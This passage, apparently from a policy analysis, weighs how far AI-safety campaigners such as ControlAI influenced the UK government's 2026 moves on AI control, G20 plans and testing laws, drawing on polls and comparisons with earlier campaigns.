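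Ministers chose inspection and testing over the shutdown power in new clause 12, which also suggests that they did not copy the campaigners. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which had better contacts among officials, may have had more influence on the plans for incident reporting that ministers announced a week earlier.

ControlAI's supporters could still have affected the timing. Lord Clement-Jones, who had signed its statement, tabled his own shutdown amendment in September, and the government has no majority in the Lords. Ministers often avoid a possible defeat by offering a milder amendment of their own. Nobody in government has said this was the reason, but it is the most plausible way the campaign could have contributed.

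### Why Burnham changed his language

On 30 November Burnham told MPs that humans had to remain in control of AI, which was closer to what the campaigners had been saying than anything from Starmer's government. In Byrne's transcript, he credits the statement to AISI, conversations with other leaders and talks with "the leading players in the labs, including Anthropic". He also praised Rishi Sunak for setting up AISI and mentioned that the King had been bringing people together to discuss AI, but he named no campaign group in that account.

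The Prime Minister's Office said Burnham had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sir Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on Saturday 28 November and asked how concerned they were about the pace of progress. AISI dated its warning letter the next day. The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions had happened only days before. Any of these would be enough to explain a stronger statement.

Burnham's wording also suggests that ControlAI's supporters did not persuade him, since he would probably have used more of their vocabulary if they had. In the announcement he warns of "Recursive Self Improvement", a term from AISI's letter, but does not use the words "superintelligence" or "extinction", which are central to ControlAI's case.

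This evidence is limited because prime ministers rarely admit to giving in to pressure groups, and it suits them to say that they acted on expert advice. Burnham also told MPs that he had picked up comments "from various quarters", which could include almost anyone. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office before May, though that was under Starmer.

The campaign's supporters can more plausibly claim to have influenced Britain's plans for the G20. Sobel proposed in July that Britain make AI safety part of its G20 presidency, and the September letter asked for an international agreement. Later that month, Burnham promised to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. This sequence is consistent with the campaign having influenced him, but he may have chosen AI anyway, since he was a new prime minister who needed a subject for the G20 and AI was an obvious one. He had already given the AI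 minister a seat at the cabinet table in July. According to Ahmed, Baroness Berger took this as a sign that he had made AI a priority.

The Centre may have influenced Burnham's speech indirectly through AISI, which funds the Centre's Loss of Control Observatory and whose directors later warned the prime minister about control. This is plausible, but AISI tests frontier models itself, so it could easily have reached the same view without the Centre.

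### Public opinion

Campaigners often say that the public is on their side. Ahmed wrote in July 2026 that public support was high but cited no poll. TIME reported in early 2025 that 87% of respondents to ControlAI's YouGov survey wanted developers to prove their systems safe, and 60% wanted to outlaw the development of AI smarter than humans.

Independent research also finds support for regulation, though not specifically for a ban. In a 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72% of people said that laws would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% about two years earlier. Both surveys predate the 2026 attacks by AI agents, so they can't show whether the attacks changed anyone's mind.

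The People's Pledge gives reason for caution about such numbers. lgonza and the co-author list strong public feeling among its advantages, because a YouGov poll found 61% in favour of a referendum before the campaign began. They say ControlAI lacked this advantage, yet ControlAI's own poll found more support for safety rules only weeks after its systematic outreach started.

The important difference is that people cared more about an EU referendum than they do about frontier AI. In October 2011, 81 Conservative MPs defied their party's instructions and voted for a referendum, and many of them had voters who might otherwise switch to the UK Independence Party. No comparable party threatens to take seats from Labour over frontier AI. Until MPs think they could lose votes over AI, 87% support for safety tests will influence them less than 61% support for a referendum influenced Conservatives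 in 2011.

### Whether signatures and warnings move governments

According to a comparison of campaigns that otherwise praises ControlAI, signatures are not the same as policy, and many campaigns stall between winning support and changing the law. The two campaigns that achieved the most in that comparison, the Big Ask and the People's Pledge, had also built public pressure outside Parliament. This suggests that ControlAI's briefings and PauseAI UK's marches might work better together than either alone, although the two groups ask for different things.

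A more basic objection is that the people who most need persuading are outside Westminster. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, published by the international affairs think tank Chatham House, argued that Britain could use its G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails but needed the support of the United States and China. Signatures from British parliamentarians cannot secure that support, but they could still help to pass a testing law for models sold in Britain, which does not need American or Chinese consent.

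Others doubt that warnings about extinction are the right way to get politicians to act. Breese describes British legislators as caught between preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with harm that AI already does, from false intelligence reports to damage to mental health. An MP with limited time may prefer to work on the problem constituents are complaining about. The human rights committee's report argues for an AI law and a new regulator almost entirely from present harm.

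The events of 2026 only partly support these critics. Coxon's warning was extremely stark, and it got attention in Parliament within days. It was probably effective because an Anthropic researcher had resigned to deliver it. ControlAI's briefers rely on the 2023 statement's signatories for the same reason.

Ministers have been more willing to act on dangers they could already see. Barker reported that on 2 December Narayan advised people to open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience" in case of attacks like the one on the Department for Work and Pensions. The government put more money into cyber defence and promised to pass the cyber bill. Barker also thought Burnham's timetable for global safeguards could "shift dramatically", judging by his first four months in office. If a campaign relies on such incidents to make its case, ministers may respond to them while still delaying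 binding rules on frontier AI.
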